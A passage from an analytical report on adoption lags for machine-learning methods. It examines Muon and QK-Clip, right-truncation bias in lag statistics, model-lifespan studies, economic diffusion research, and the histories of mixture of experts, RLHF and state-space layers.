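A third problem was how to run Muon on many GPUs. AdamW treats every weight separately, so each GPU can update its own share. Muon needs the complete matrix, so Liu and colleagues wrote a program that gathers the pieces, computes the update and discards what each GPU doesn't need. They released this code along with Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. In their scaling experiments, Muon needed about 52% of the training compute that AdamW needed for similar performance.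 *Fantastic Optimizers* found a smaller gain, and differences in how well each team tuned AdamW may explain some of the gap.

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its next large model, followed in July. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, some attention scores, which come from multiplying queries by keys, exceeded 1,000. Scores that large can make training unstable or ruin it, though this problem had not stopped Moonlight. One existing remedy acted too late, and another didn't work with multi-head latent attention, which Moonshot had adopted from DeepSeek for Kimi K2.

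The team addressed this with a step called QK-Clip. Whenever the highest score S in a head exceeds 100, the program multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(100/S). If S is 400, both sets of weights halve and the scores fall to a quarter, which brings the maximum back to 100. During the training of Kimi K2, the highest scores reached 100 early and settled below it after roughly 30% of the steps, and the loss never jumped suddenly. Sebastian Raschka, who compares the designs of open models, thought the loss curve was less exceptional than others did, because another model's had been about as smooth. As far as he knew, no production model of this size had used Muon before.

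Muon took nine months to get from the contest record of October 2024 to Kimi K2, the same as the median lag in the table. That was quick for an optimizer, given that the default it displaced was about seven years old, but not for a component.

The lag is nine months if we count from the first version that clearly worked, but about ten years if we count from 2015, when Carlson and colleagues trained neural networks with a related technique. Tuddenham and colleagues tried another version in 2022 and reported that a well-tuned standard optimizer beat it.

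Kimi K2's training run was also much smaller than the largest of its day. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3×10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the figure for Grok 4. Kimi K2 would not count as adoption at scale under the factor-of-ten rule.

Other developers soon adopted Muon. The Chinese company Zhipu AI used it for GLM-4.5, also released in July 2025, and for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. According to PyTorch, unmodified Muon worked less well with multi-head latent attention, so Zhipu had to split certain matrices and treat each attention head separately for GLM-5. DeepSeek (2026) lists Muon among the main innovations of V4, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model released in April 2026. Diogenes's *Kimi K3* describes a "Per-Head Muon" in Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model of July 2026.

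Adding Muon to common training software also took some work. The DeepSpeed library stored gradients as one long list of numbers, which suited Adam. Because Muon works on matrices, DeepSpeed's developers had to apply it earlier, before the gradients were flattened into that list. PyTorch now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's original step size and Moonshot's.

Researchers have continued to test Muon since its adoption. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared it with AdamW on models of 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, at up to about 5×10^22 FLOP. Muon did as well or better throughout and, unlike AdamW, kept improving when each training step used more data. However, one type of layer trained better with AdamW, so Muon was only a partial replacement.

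### Other components adopted in 2026

DeepSeek-V4 also uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which change how each layer's output combines with the outputs of earlier layers and keep the signal stable across layers. DeepSeek posted the paper on this method on the last day of 2025 and released V4 less than four months later. V4 keeps two components from the table, DeepSeekMoE and multi-token prediction. Multi-token prediction has spread widely since DeepSeek-V3, and Raschka finds it in models from Zhipu, Alibaba's Qwen team, Nvidia and Xiaomi, among others.

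Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) names Kimi Delta Attention as one of the two design changes the model is built on. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a small running memory instead, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. Moonshot introduced the method in October 2025 in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, and nine months later released the weights of Kimi K3, which is almost 60 times as large.

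Kimi K3 also contains a version of latent experts, which work on a compressed form of each token. Nvidia had released a 120-billion-parameter model with latent experts, Nemotron 3 Super, only four months earlier, in March 2026.

Moonshot took longer to adopt DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computation attention needs by having each token attend to only a selection of the earlier ones. DeepSeek introduced it with V3.2 in September 2025 and used it again in V4 seven months later. Moonshot adopted it in Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, 14 months after DeepSeek introduced it. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it replaced multi-head latent attention in 24 of the model's 93 layers, while the other 69 kept Kimi Delta Attention.

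## Allowing for methods that are still waiting

The lags measured so far include only methods that were eventually adopted. Long waits that began recently have not ended, so they are missing from the data, which makes the adoption of recent methods look faster than it is. Statisticians call this bias right truncation.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers publish one method a year from 1986 onwards, and each method has an even chance of waiting 3 years or 25 years before adoption. The expected lag is 14 years, whatever the publication date. At the end of 2026, somebody lists the methods adopted so far and calculates the lag for each.

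A method published in 2001 with a 25-year wait is adopted in 2026, just in time to be on the list. A method published in 2002 with the same wait would not be adopted until 2027, so the list contains only 3-year lags for methods published from 2002 onwards.

| Year of publication | Methods published | Expected number on the list | Average lag on the list | Share adopted within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
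| 1986 to 2001 | 16 | 16 | 14 years | One half |
| 2002 to 2023 | 22 | 11 | 3 years | One half |
| 2024 to 2026 | 3 | 0 | None | Not yet known |

A plot of these lags would show a drop from 14 years to 3 just after the turn of the century, and readers might well attribute the drop to the internet.

Waits in machine learning are long enough for this to matter. If a method published in 2012 takes 17 years to reach a large training run, as the LSTM did, it will first be used in one in 2029.

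The same bias arises in medicine. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates it with a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died in less than 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died in less than five. People in the sample who fell ill later would therefore have a shorter average time to death, even if the disease killed no faster.

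Truncation is harder to deal with than censoring, the more familiar problem of unfinished waits. A wait is censored if the analyst knows that the method exists and that nobody has adopted it yet, so the analyst can at least record that the lag is longer than, say, eight years. A truncated wait is missing from the data. Truncation is the main problem in histories of machine learning, because people compile them by starting from the methods that succeeded.

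### Follow-up windows

The simplest remedy is to give every method the same amount of time. The analyst groups methods into cohorts by year or period of publication, chooses a follow-up window, such as three years from publication, and finds the share of each cohort adopted within that window. In the worked example, the share is one half in every cohort from 1986 to 2023, which correctly shows that nothing changed. The cohorts of 2024 to 2026 are left out because they have not yet had three years.

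The calculation requires a list of all the methods in each cohort, including those that nobody has adopted. It also ignores adoption after the window closes. If the slow half of the methods started to take 40 years instead of 25, the three-year share would still be one half. A longer window includes more of the slow methods but leaves fewer cohorts to compare, and a 25-year window would exclude everything published after 2001. For machine learning, five years is a reasonable compromise. At the end of 2026, a five-year window covers every cohort up to 2021. It counts the transformer, which took 20 months, as adopted within the window, but not the LSTM, which took 17 years.

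An analyst who has data only on completed lags can still correct some of the bias. One statistical method that Seaman and colleagues review works backwards from the longest lag and compares each lag only with methods old enough to have shown it. The list in the worked example has 19 lags of 3 years and 8 of 25 years. Without correction, 70% of methods appear to have found use within three years. But only 16 of the listed methods were published by 2001, early enough to show a 25-year lag, and 8 of them did. The corrected estimate is therefore that half of all methods take 25 years and half take three, which matches the true split in the example.

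This works only if the records go back further than the longest wait. At the end of 2010, the earliest 25-year wait in the example would still have had a year to run, so every completed lag would have been exactly three years, and no calculation on the list could have revealed the slow half. Seaman and colleagues warn that an analyst who sees no long delays may conclude that they are rare, when some members of the population take far longer than the rest. Their example is very ill patients whom doctors keep alive on ventilators for a long time. They add that a statistical model can fit all the observed delays perfectly and still be wrong about the unobserved ones.

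### Catalogues taken from one model

The bias is clearest in a catalogue of the methods used in a single model. Lag here is the model's release date minus the method's publication date. Since the release date is the same for every method, the lag must fall by exactly one year for each later year of publication.

When DeepSeek-V3 came out in late December 2024, for example, the AdamW optimizer was 7.1 years old by Barnett's dates. ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing the training program's records among the GPUs, was 5.2 years old, and FP8-LM, a way of training with 8-bit numbers, was 1.2. Plotted against publication date, these ages form a straight downward line, and they would do so even if adoption had been slowing down for a decade.

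The earlier table of 12 components has a milder form of the same bias, because each lag in it ends at the first large model to use the component.

Combining catalogues from models of different years would remove the straight line, but a growing research literature would still lower the average age of the methods in new models, even if each method waited as long as before. Suppose the waits are still 3 or 25 years with equal probability, and a developer in 2026 adopts every method that becomes ready that year. Those are half of the methods published in 2023 and half of those published in 2001. If researchers published the same number in both years, the average age is 14 years. If they published ten times as many in 2023, it is five years.

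Epidemiologists see the same effect early in an outbreak, when infections are growing exponentially and most cases are recent. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* notes that truncation distorts an overall average less once an outbreak has slowed. It can still distort an analysis that uses time as a predictor, such as a trend in lags by publication year.

### How quickly language models reach peak use

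*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), a study of how scientists use language models, reported a large acceleration in April 2026. It followed 62 models, from BERT's early successors to GPT-4 and Llama 2, through 108,514 papers that cited them. Many of those papers only mention a model in passing, so Trišović had GPT-4.1-mini read each citing sentence and decide whether the researchers had used the cited model to produce their results. It classified 22,504 papers as adopters. In a hand-checked sample, it found about 58% of the true cases of adoption and wrongly counted 6% of the other sentences as adoption.

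Trišović then counted each model's adopting papers in each year through 2025 and divided each count by the model's highest yearly count. She fitted these fractions with a quadratic curve, which rises to a single peak and falls symmetrically. A model's time to peak is its age at the top of the curve, and its lifespan is how long the curve stays above half its maximum. Both measures were available for 57 models.

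With each later year of release, the time to peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan 23% shorter. When she fitted a single curve to all the models released in a given year, the time to peak was 4.0 years for 2019 models and 1.5 years for 2023 models. The results barely changed when she kept only one model from each family, counting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as one family. Adjusting for the number of parameters made the fall in time to peak slightly steeper, at 30% per year of release. She suggests that newer models are displacing older ones sooner, but notes that her data do not identify the cause.

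However, the older models also had more time to peak. The 2019 cohort could be observed for up to about 6.5 years, and the 2023 cohort for only up to 2.5. We calculated the last two columns of this table from her cohort results.

| Release year | Age at peak, in years | Oldest observable age, in years | Peak as a share of the oldest age | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 62% | Start of 2023 |
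| 2020 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 62% | Mid-2023 |
| 2021 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 64% | Late 2023 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 57% | Start of 2024 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 60% | Mid-2024 |

In every cohort, the peak falls near 60% of the oldest age the data could show. The release dates span four years, but the peaks all fall within about a year and a half. This is close to the pattern in a single-model catalogue, where every lag ends on the same date. If scientists had left all the older models for one wave of better ones at about the same time, the newer models among those they left would have peaked sooner after release, even if nothing else had changed.

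The fitting procedure can also find a peak where none has occurred. Suppose a model from 2023 reached 20% of its best year's use in 2023, 90% in 2024 and 100% in 2025. Its use has never fallen, but the only quadratic through those three points peaks at an age of 2.2 years, just inside the data, so the model counts as having peaked. It is also given a lifespan, because the curve falls to half its maximum about a year after the data end. By our calculation, any model with three years of rising use counts as having peaked if its second increase is less than a third of its first. Trišović classified 19 of the 21 models from 2023 as past their peak and only one as still rising, but she advises caution about this cohort because a quadratic always fits three points exactly.

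The entry rule adds to the bias because a model needed at least three years of observed adoption to be in the sample. A model from 2019 could meet that requirement even if scientists ignored it until 2022. A model from 2023 needed adopters in every year from 2023 to 2025, so slow starters from that cohort are missing.

Trišović addresses the concern about short observation periods by repeating the analysis with a minimum age. Her appendix reports that time to peak falls by 27.2% per release year with at least two observable years, 23.5% with at least three, and 17.9% with at least four. She argues that if short observation periods had produced the trend, it would instead collapse towards zero.

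That is not correct for an artifact in which the peak always falls at a fixed share of the observable period, because excluding the youngest models still leaves cohorts observed for different lengths of time. If every peak fell at 60% of the oldest observable age, we calculate that the same three analyses would give falls of about 21%, 19% and 17%. Her estimates are higher, but only by about one percentage point in the strictest test, so the minimum-age check doesn't rule the artifact out.

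A better test compares cohorts at the same age, and her published curves allow a rough version. Between the ages of 1.5 and 2.5 years, average use rose by 20 to 25% of its peak level for the 2019, 2020 and 2021 cohorts, was flat for the 2022 cohort, and fell by about 40% for the 2023 cohort. (These are also our calculations, from rounded coefficients.) Truncation cannot explain this difference, so something probably did change for the newest models. The change looks more like a break after 2021 than a steady fall of 27% a year. Part of it may come from missing data, because her February 2026 snapshot of the literature may lack some papers from late 2025, which would lower the last year's count for every cohort.

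Even a sound estimate of this trend would describe models, not methods. Trišović excluded new attention mechanisms, compression techniques and training software because scientists cite these as techniques and do not use them as research tools. All the models in her sample are transformers, so the underlying method stayed the same as one model replaced another. She also measures time to peak from the release of a finished model, when the methods inside it have already been adopted.

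### Methods that nobody adopts

Every method in the worked example eventually succeeds, but most real ones do not. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) investigated why the most widely used transformers contained so few of the many modifications proposed since 2017. They tested more than 40 of them in the same code, with the same training recipe, in a model of about 220 million parameters. Most of the reported gains disappeared or were no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same model. It seems that many proposals had helped only in the particular setting where their inventors tested them.

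Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They compared 19 modifications with an unmodified baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, using the same data and settings for each, and scored the models on 12 standard tests of language and reasoning. Six did noticeably better than the baseline, six did worse, and seven were about the same. A few of 19 comparisons are likely to look good by luck, and only two improvements remained after a correction for this. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters.

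These tests probably understate the number of failures among published methods. They included only modifications with at least one published result on a model with 500 million parameters or more, and many ideas never have such a result. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each modification, so some may have performed worse than they could have.

A poor result also doesn't prove that a method will never be used. The original form of hyper-connections scored below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion, yet DeepSeek-V4 uses a constrained version. Until someone finds such a fix, we can't tell whether a method is still waiting to be adopted or never will be.

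Optimizers show the same pattern. Muon went from a contest record to use in Kimi K2 in nine months, but few of the other proposed replacements for AdamW have reached large models. Muon's lag is therefore weak evidence of how long a new optimizer takes to be adopted, since the typical one has not yet been used at that scale and may never be.

Leaving out the failures can reverse a conclusion. Suppose researchers published 10 methods a year in the 1990s, and developers adopted two of them within three years. Suppose researchers now publish 100 a year, and developers adopt five within three years. A list of successes would show more than twice as many quick adoptions, even though the share of methods adopted quickly had fallen from 20% to 5%. The average lag also has no clear meaning when many methods are never adopted, but the share adopted within a set period can always be calculated.

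Economists faced a similar problem when studying which electric utilities adopt new technology first. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* argues that the usual models fail to separate a firm's willingness to adopt from its number of opportunities. A utility that often builds power plants has more chances to choose a new design than one that rarely builds, so it may adopt sooner even if it is no more willing. The study included decisions not to adopt as well as decisions to adopt, and found that the usual models could overstate the effect of firm size by a factor of two and understate the effects of ownership and costs by a factor of two to four.

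The equivalent for machine learning would be to count the large training runs in which developers could have used a method but didn't. If developers now start ten times as many large runs each year, the first use of a method will come sooner even if each developer is as cautious as before. The shorter lag would be real, but it would come from more opportunities to try new methods, not from greater willingness to try them.

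A sound study would therefore sample methods by publication date, regardless of whether they later succeeded. It might take every new optimizer and network design presented at certain conferences in 1997, 2007 and 2017, and calculate what share from each year was used in a large training run within five years. Wissner-Gross started from breakthroughs and Barnett from finished models, so neither's data can provide these shares.

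### How economists measure adoption lags

Economists have studied adoption lags across a much wider range of technologies. In a 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach up to 166 countries. The lag between invention and adoption averaged 47 years, or 45 in the version published in 2010. The lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later, and this trend was about as strong before 1950 as after. Because the lags measure when an invention reached each country, the closest parallel in machine learning is the spread of a method from one developer to others.

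Comin and Hobijn inferred the date of adoption from the shape of a technology's growth curve, so they did not need to observe it. Their equation models the logarithm of use as the sum of a constant, terms for national income and a steady trend, and a term proportional to ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens. It grows ten times as fast five years after adoption as it does after 50 years. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the country must therefore have adopted the technology recently.

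Merchant steamships show how this works. The US curve was nearly flat early in the data, which implies adoption in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina's curve was steeper, which gives an estimated adoption date of 1868. The estimates for Japan and Nigeria are 1901 and 1959.

This approach partly solves the problem of unfinished data, because it can include a country while a technology is still spreading there. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, add that the records need not start at the adoption date, as long as they cover some of the curved part. The method fails when records miss that part or are too noisy. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their 1,278 combinations of country and technology, most of them because the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the invention.

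But a country that has not yet adopted a technology has no curve, so the data still omit late adopters (right truncation). Comin and Hobijn required more than ten annual observations, and their data end in 2003, so a country had to have recorded use of a technology by 1993. For the internet, which Comin and Mestieri date to 1983, this requirement excludes any lag longer than about ten years. In the later paper, the internet's average lag is six years, the shortest of any technology.

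Truncation cannot explain the older part of the trend. In Comin and Mestieri's estimates, steam and motor ships, invented in 1788, took an average of 110 years to be adopted, while cars, invented in 1885, took 36. Nine-tenths of the countries measured had adopted cars within 65 years, although the data covered a long enough period to show lags of more than a century. So there is good evidence that lags shortened between the steamship and the car, but much weaker evidence that they shortened for the technologies of the late twentieth century.

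The choice of technologies introduces a further bias. Comin and Mestieri began with 104 technologies and kept the 25 that had good data in both rich and poor countries and records of their early spread. They treated these as representative of all technologies invented over two centuries. But an invention from the 1970s had only about 30 years to become common enough to qualify, while one from the 1820s had almost 200, so technologies that spread slowly could qualify only if they were old.

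*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, an update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization, shows how much this matters. It extends the data to 2023 and to 31 technologies, and reports that adoption lags fell by about 0.9% with each later year of invention before 1990 and by 5.7% after. The second figure is based on only three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. 4G dates from 2009, so no country in the data could have taken more than 14 years to adopt it, and there were usable estimates for only 32 of the 139 countries.

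The other three additions were solar power, wind power and electric cars. The study dates solar power to 1954 and electric cars to 1973, and finds average lags of 56 and 37 years. Both lags ended in about 2010, too late for a data set that stopped in 2003. In the new estimates, the seven older entries invented between 1950 and 1983, such as personal computers and mobile phones, have an average lag of 13 years. By our calculation, adding solar power, wind power and electric cars raises the average for that period to 21 years. Any technologies from those decades that have not yet been adopted would raise it further.

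## Checking the trend against slow adoptions since 2012

The decades-long lags in the popular comparison are those of backpropagation and the LSTM, on which researchers build whole models. The nine-month median from Barnett's catalogue is based mostly on drop-in components. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from comparing old foundational methods with new components.

### Foundations and drop-in components

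A foundation is a method that developers can adopt only by rebuilding the model or the system that trains it. The transformer was a foundation for developers who had been using LSTMs. Developers can adopt a drop-in component, such as RMSNorm, without this rebuilding.

The equations don't always show whether a method is a component or a foundation. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one block in each transformer layer, so it looks like a component. But in a large model the experts are spread across many chips, and the developer has to rewrite the software that moves data between them, so we count it as a foundation.

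In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between methods that help at any scale, such as rotary position embedding and FlashAttention, and methods that help mainly in large training runs, such as the transformer and mixture of experts. They trained small language models at two sizes. Together, the methods in the first group gave a compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5. Those in the second group made the smaller models worse than the baseline and left the larger ones about equal to it. If foundations tend to fall in the second group, a developer can test a component cheaply but may have to pay for most of the rebuilding before learning whether a foundation works.

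The popular comparison uses methods of the same kind, since backpropagation, the LSTM and the transformer are all foundations. But the transformer is its only recent example. The three methods below are also foundations from after 2012, and all spread more slowly than the transformer. Diffusion models, which date from 2015 and reached mass use in image generators in 2022, would be a fourth. We chose the three because they were slow, so they can show that long waits still happen but not how often.

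### Sparse mixture of experts

The idea of mixtures of experts is more than thirty years old. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained a group of small networks to tell vowels apart, with each network handling a simple part of the task. Every expert in these early systems was a complete network, according to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022). In 2013, Eigen and colleagues put mixtures of experts inside the layers of a deep network, but their program ran every expert on every input, so it saved no computation.

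In January 2017, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described the version that saves computation, a sparse layer. A small network called the router multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix to get one score per expert. It converts the k highest scores into weights that add up to one. Only those k experts run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs. Adding experts therefore adds parameters but almost no arithmetic per token. In one test, a language model with 4,096 experts, of which four ran at a time, had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than models that did the same amount of arithmetic. The largest model had 137 billion parameters in its expert layer, which was between two LSTM layers.

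An expert that gets slightly more tokens early on learns faster, so the router sends it still more, and the other experts hardly learn at all. This imbalance also wastes hardware, because chips with idle experts must wait for the chip with the busy one. In a test with 256 experts, the busiest received 17.8 times the average load. Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the training objective, one for unequal total router weights across experts and one for unequal numbers of examples. With both penalties, the ratio fell to 1.14, and perplexity fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

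The other major difficulty was communication between chips. A large model's experts don't fit on one chip, so each token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back. Fedus and colleagues note that most routing schemes need two of these transfers per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass, with every chip sending data to every other. In 2017, a cluster of GPUs could do arithmetic thousands of times faster than it could move numbers between devices, so Shazeer's team made each expert large enough to do thousands of operations for every number it received.

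Small batches made the problem worse. If a chip processes 1,024 examples and the router picks 4 of 256 experts for each, the average expert receives only 16 examples, too few to use a GPU well. To fix this, the team pooled the examples from all the chips before sending them to the experts.

On Google's English-to-French data, a mixture-of-experts translation model beat the company's LSTM system after one sixth of the training time. But the transformer paper came out five months later, and researchers turned to transformers instead. Fedus and colleagues describe follow-up work on sparse experts as "relatively dormant" in this period. The transformer's rapid spread probably delayed large-scale use of mixture of experts, which engineers now had to fit into a new kind of model.

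In June 2020, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, put experts into every other layer of a transformer that translated 100 languages into English. The model had 600 billion parameters and trained in four days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips. An ordinary, or dense, transformer with 2.3 billion parameters took six weeks on the same number of cores and translated less well. To keep the load even, the program limited how many tokens each expert could accept, and tokens over the limit skipped the layer. Engineers previously had to work out by hand how to divide a model among chips and where to insert the communication. With GShard, they labelled a few arrays and the compiler did this work automatically.

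*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, January 2021) introduced the Switch Transformer, which simplified the method further by sending each token to just one expert. Its largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters and reached a given level of quality four times as fast as a dense model with the same compute budget. Each expert could accept an equal share of the batch's tokens, multiplied by a safety margin. With 64,000 tokens, 64 experts and a margin of 1.25, the limit is 1,250 tokens per expert. Typically, fewer than 1% of tokens exceeded the limit.

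Training was still unreliable. A test model failed when it used a fast 16-bit number format throughout, so the team ran the router's calculations in 32 bits and left the rest in 16. That fixed the test model, but a 395-billion-parameter model that did more arithmetic per token was still sometimes unstable.

The method first met this report's rule for adoption with the Switch Transformer. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) puts that model's training compute at 8.2×10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's. GShard, at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, was too small to count. The lag from publication to adoption is therefore 48 months.

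Most developers nevertheless kept training dense models. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer blamed complexity, training difficulties, communication overhead and the success of dense models, which left little reason to try anything else.

People also doubted the quality of large sparse models, which predicted text well but adapted poorly to reasoning tasks. In 2022, Clark and colleagues suggested that the advantage of sparse models shrank with size and would vanish at about 900 billion parameters, but Fedus and colleagues point out that the models in that study were trained on only 130 billion tokens. Google's GLaM had eased some of the doubts in December 2021. It used 64 larger experts per layer instead of thousands of small ones, and it beat GPT-3 with about half the arithmetic per token.

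Outside Google, the change came with Mixtral, whose weights the French company Mistral released in December 2023. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Its router is nearly the same as the 2017 one, but without the random noise. Mixtral uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time, and it matched or beat Meta's dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most tests. Mistral also contributed code to vLLM, a free program for running language models, so that others could run Mixtral efficiently.

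DeepSeek-V3 followed a year later with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Its developers addressed both of the earlier problems. Because a balancing penalty interferes with training the model to predict text, they relied mainly on a different method. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the program adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. No token had to skip a layer during training.

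Communication took about as long as computation, so the GPUs would otherwise have spent roughly half their time waiting. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduler that moves one batch's data while the GPUs compute on another. They also restricted each token to experts on at most four machines, because the links between machines were about a third as fast as those within a machine.

Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, credits DeepSeek-V3 with starting the revival of mixture of experts. In 2025, Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's largest Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 all used the method. Mistral returned to it that December with a 675-billion-parameter model that copied DeepSeek-V3's design almost exactly. The share of parameters used for each token has also fallen, from 28% in Mixtral to 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 and, according to the software company Druva,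 1.8% in Kimi K3.

Mixture of experts took four years to reach one very large training run and about eight to become the usual choice for large open-weight models. Companies that keep their designs secret may have moved earlier, and Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used the method. Better software was probably the main reason the method spread. Mixtral's router is similar to the 2017 one, which suggests that fixes to the method mattered less at first, though they helped DeepSeek use it at a much larger scale. Chatbots also encouraged adoption, because once millions of people were using them, a model that did less arithmetic per token saved money every day.

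### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. A programmer can easily define the reward for a game by using its score, but it is hard to define one for writing a good summary. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's choices between outputs.

Christiano and colleagues presented the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* on 12 June 2017, the same day as the transformer paper. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r so that the predicted probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B was e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If A scores one point higher than B, that probability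 is 73%. The program then trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The robot started from nothing, but a language model can't. If a model produces gibberish, a person comparing two of its answers has no basis for preferring either. The reward model also has to process text well enough to apply a few thousand judgements to answers it has never seen. And people are too slow to teach a model language by comparing answers. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, whereas a large feedback project collects tens of thousands of choices. RLHF can steer a model towards the better of the answers it can already give, but the model must first learn to give them in some other way.

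OpenAI's attempts fit this account. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After 60,000 comparisons, the model summarized mostly by copying sentences from the source. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and worked much more closely with the people who compared the summaries. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of a model ten times its size that had only imitated human examples.

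In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's outputs. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, then trained it to score well on a reward model based on the rankings. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model discouraged it from producing odd text that happened to score well. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

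RLHF is a foundation because it adds a new stage to training. The usual version keeps four networks in memory at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and a network that estimates future reward. The developer must also recruit and supervise people to judge the model's outputs. RLHF takes little compute compared with pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

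The size of training runs is a poor measure of adoption for a method like RLHF, so it makes more sense to measure the lag up to product releases. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022, 55 months after the 2017 paper. ChatGPT, the first mass-market product built on RLHF, came out 65 months after the paper.

The wait ended mainly because more compute went into the models to which people applied the method. The formula for the reward model hardly changed between the robots of 2017 and InstructGPT, and the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT also dated from 2017. But the lack of a capable base model can't explain the whole delay, because GPT-3 was ready by May 2020 and its successor trained on feedback took another 20 months. Some of that time presumably went into learning how to collect good judgements. ChatGPT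 then gave the method a new use, since a chatbot for the public needs to follow instructions more than a text predictor for programmers does.

### State-space and linear-attention layers

Ordinary attention takes a lot of memory and compute on long texts because the model has to store and search the keys and values of all earlier tokens. State-space and linear-attention layers replace this growing store with a fixed-size memory.

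Linear attention works by rearranging a sum. Attention scores each earlier token by comparing its key k with the current query q, then adds up the values v weighted by those scores. If the score is just the product k·q, without the usual step that makes the scores add up to one, the sum of v(k·q) over all earlier tokens equals the sum of vkᵀ, multiplied by q. The sum of vkᵀ is a single matrix, so the model can update it with each new token and then discard the token. Katharopoulos and colleagues published a version of this in June 2020 in *Transformers are RNNs*. According to *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, such early variants made models less accurate and never caught on.

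State-space layers came from the mathematics of control systems. The memory h follows the rule h_t = Ah_{t−1} + Bx_t, where x_t is the new input, and the output is y_t = Ch_t. Written out, the output is CBx_t + CABx_{t−1} + CA²Bx_{t−2} and so on, a sum with fixed weights that a GPU can compute for the whole text at once. But calculating those weights took too much computation. In October 2021, Gu, Goel and Ré solved this problem with S4, in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, by giving the matrix A a special form. S4 was the first model to succeed at Path-X, where earlier models had done no better than guessing. The test requires tracing a line through an image presented as a sequence of 16,384 pixels.

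S4 was worse at language. Because A, B and C are the same for every token, the layer can't store a name and skip a filler word. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in December 2023, computes B, C and the size of the memory's update from the token itself. The fast calculation requires fixed weights, so Mamba can't use it. Gu and Dao instead wrote a GPU program that runs the step-by-step version in parallel and keeps the memory on the fastest part of the chip. With about 3 billion parameters, Mamba matched transformers twice its size.

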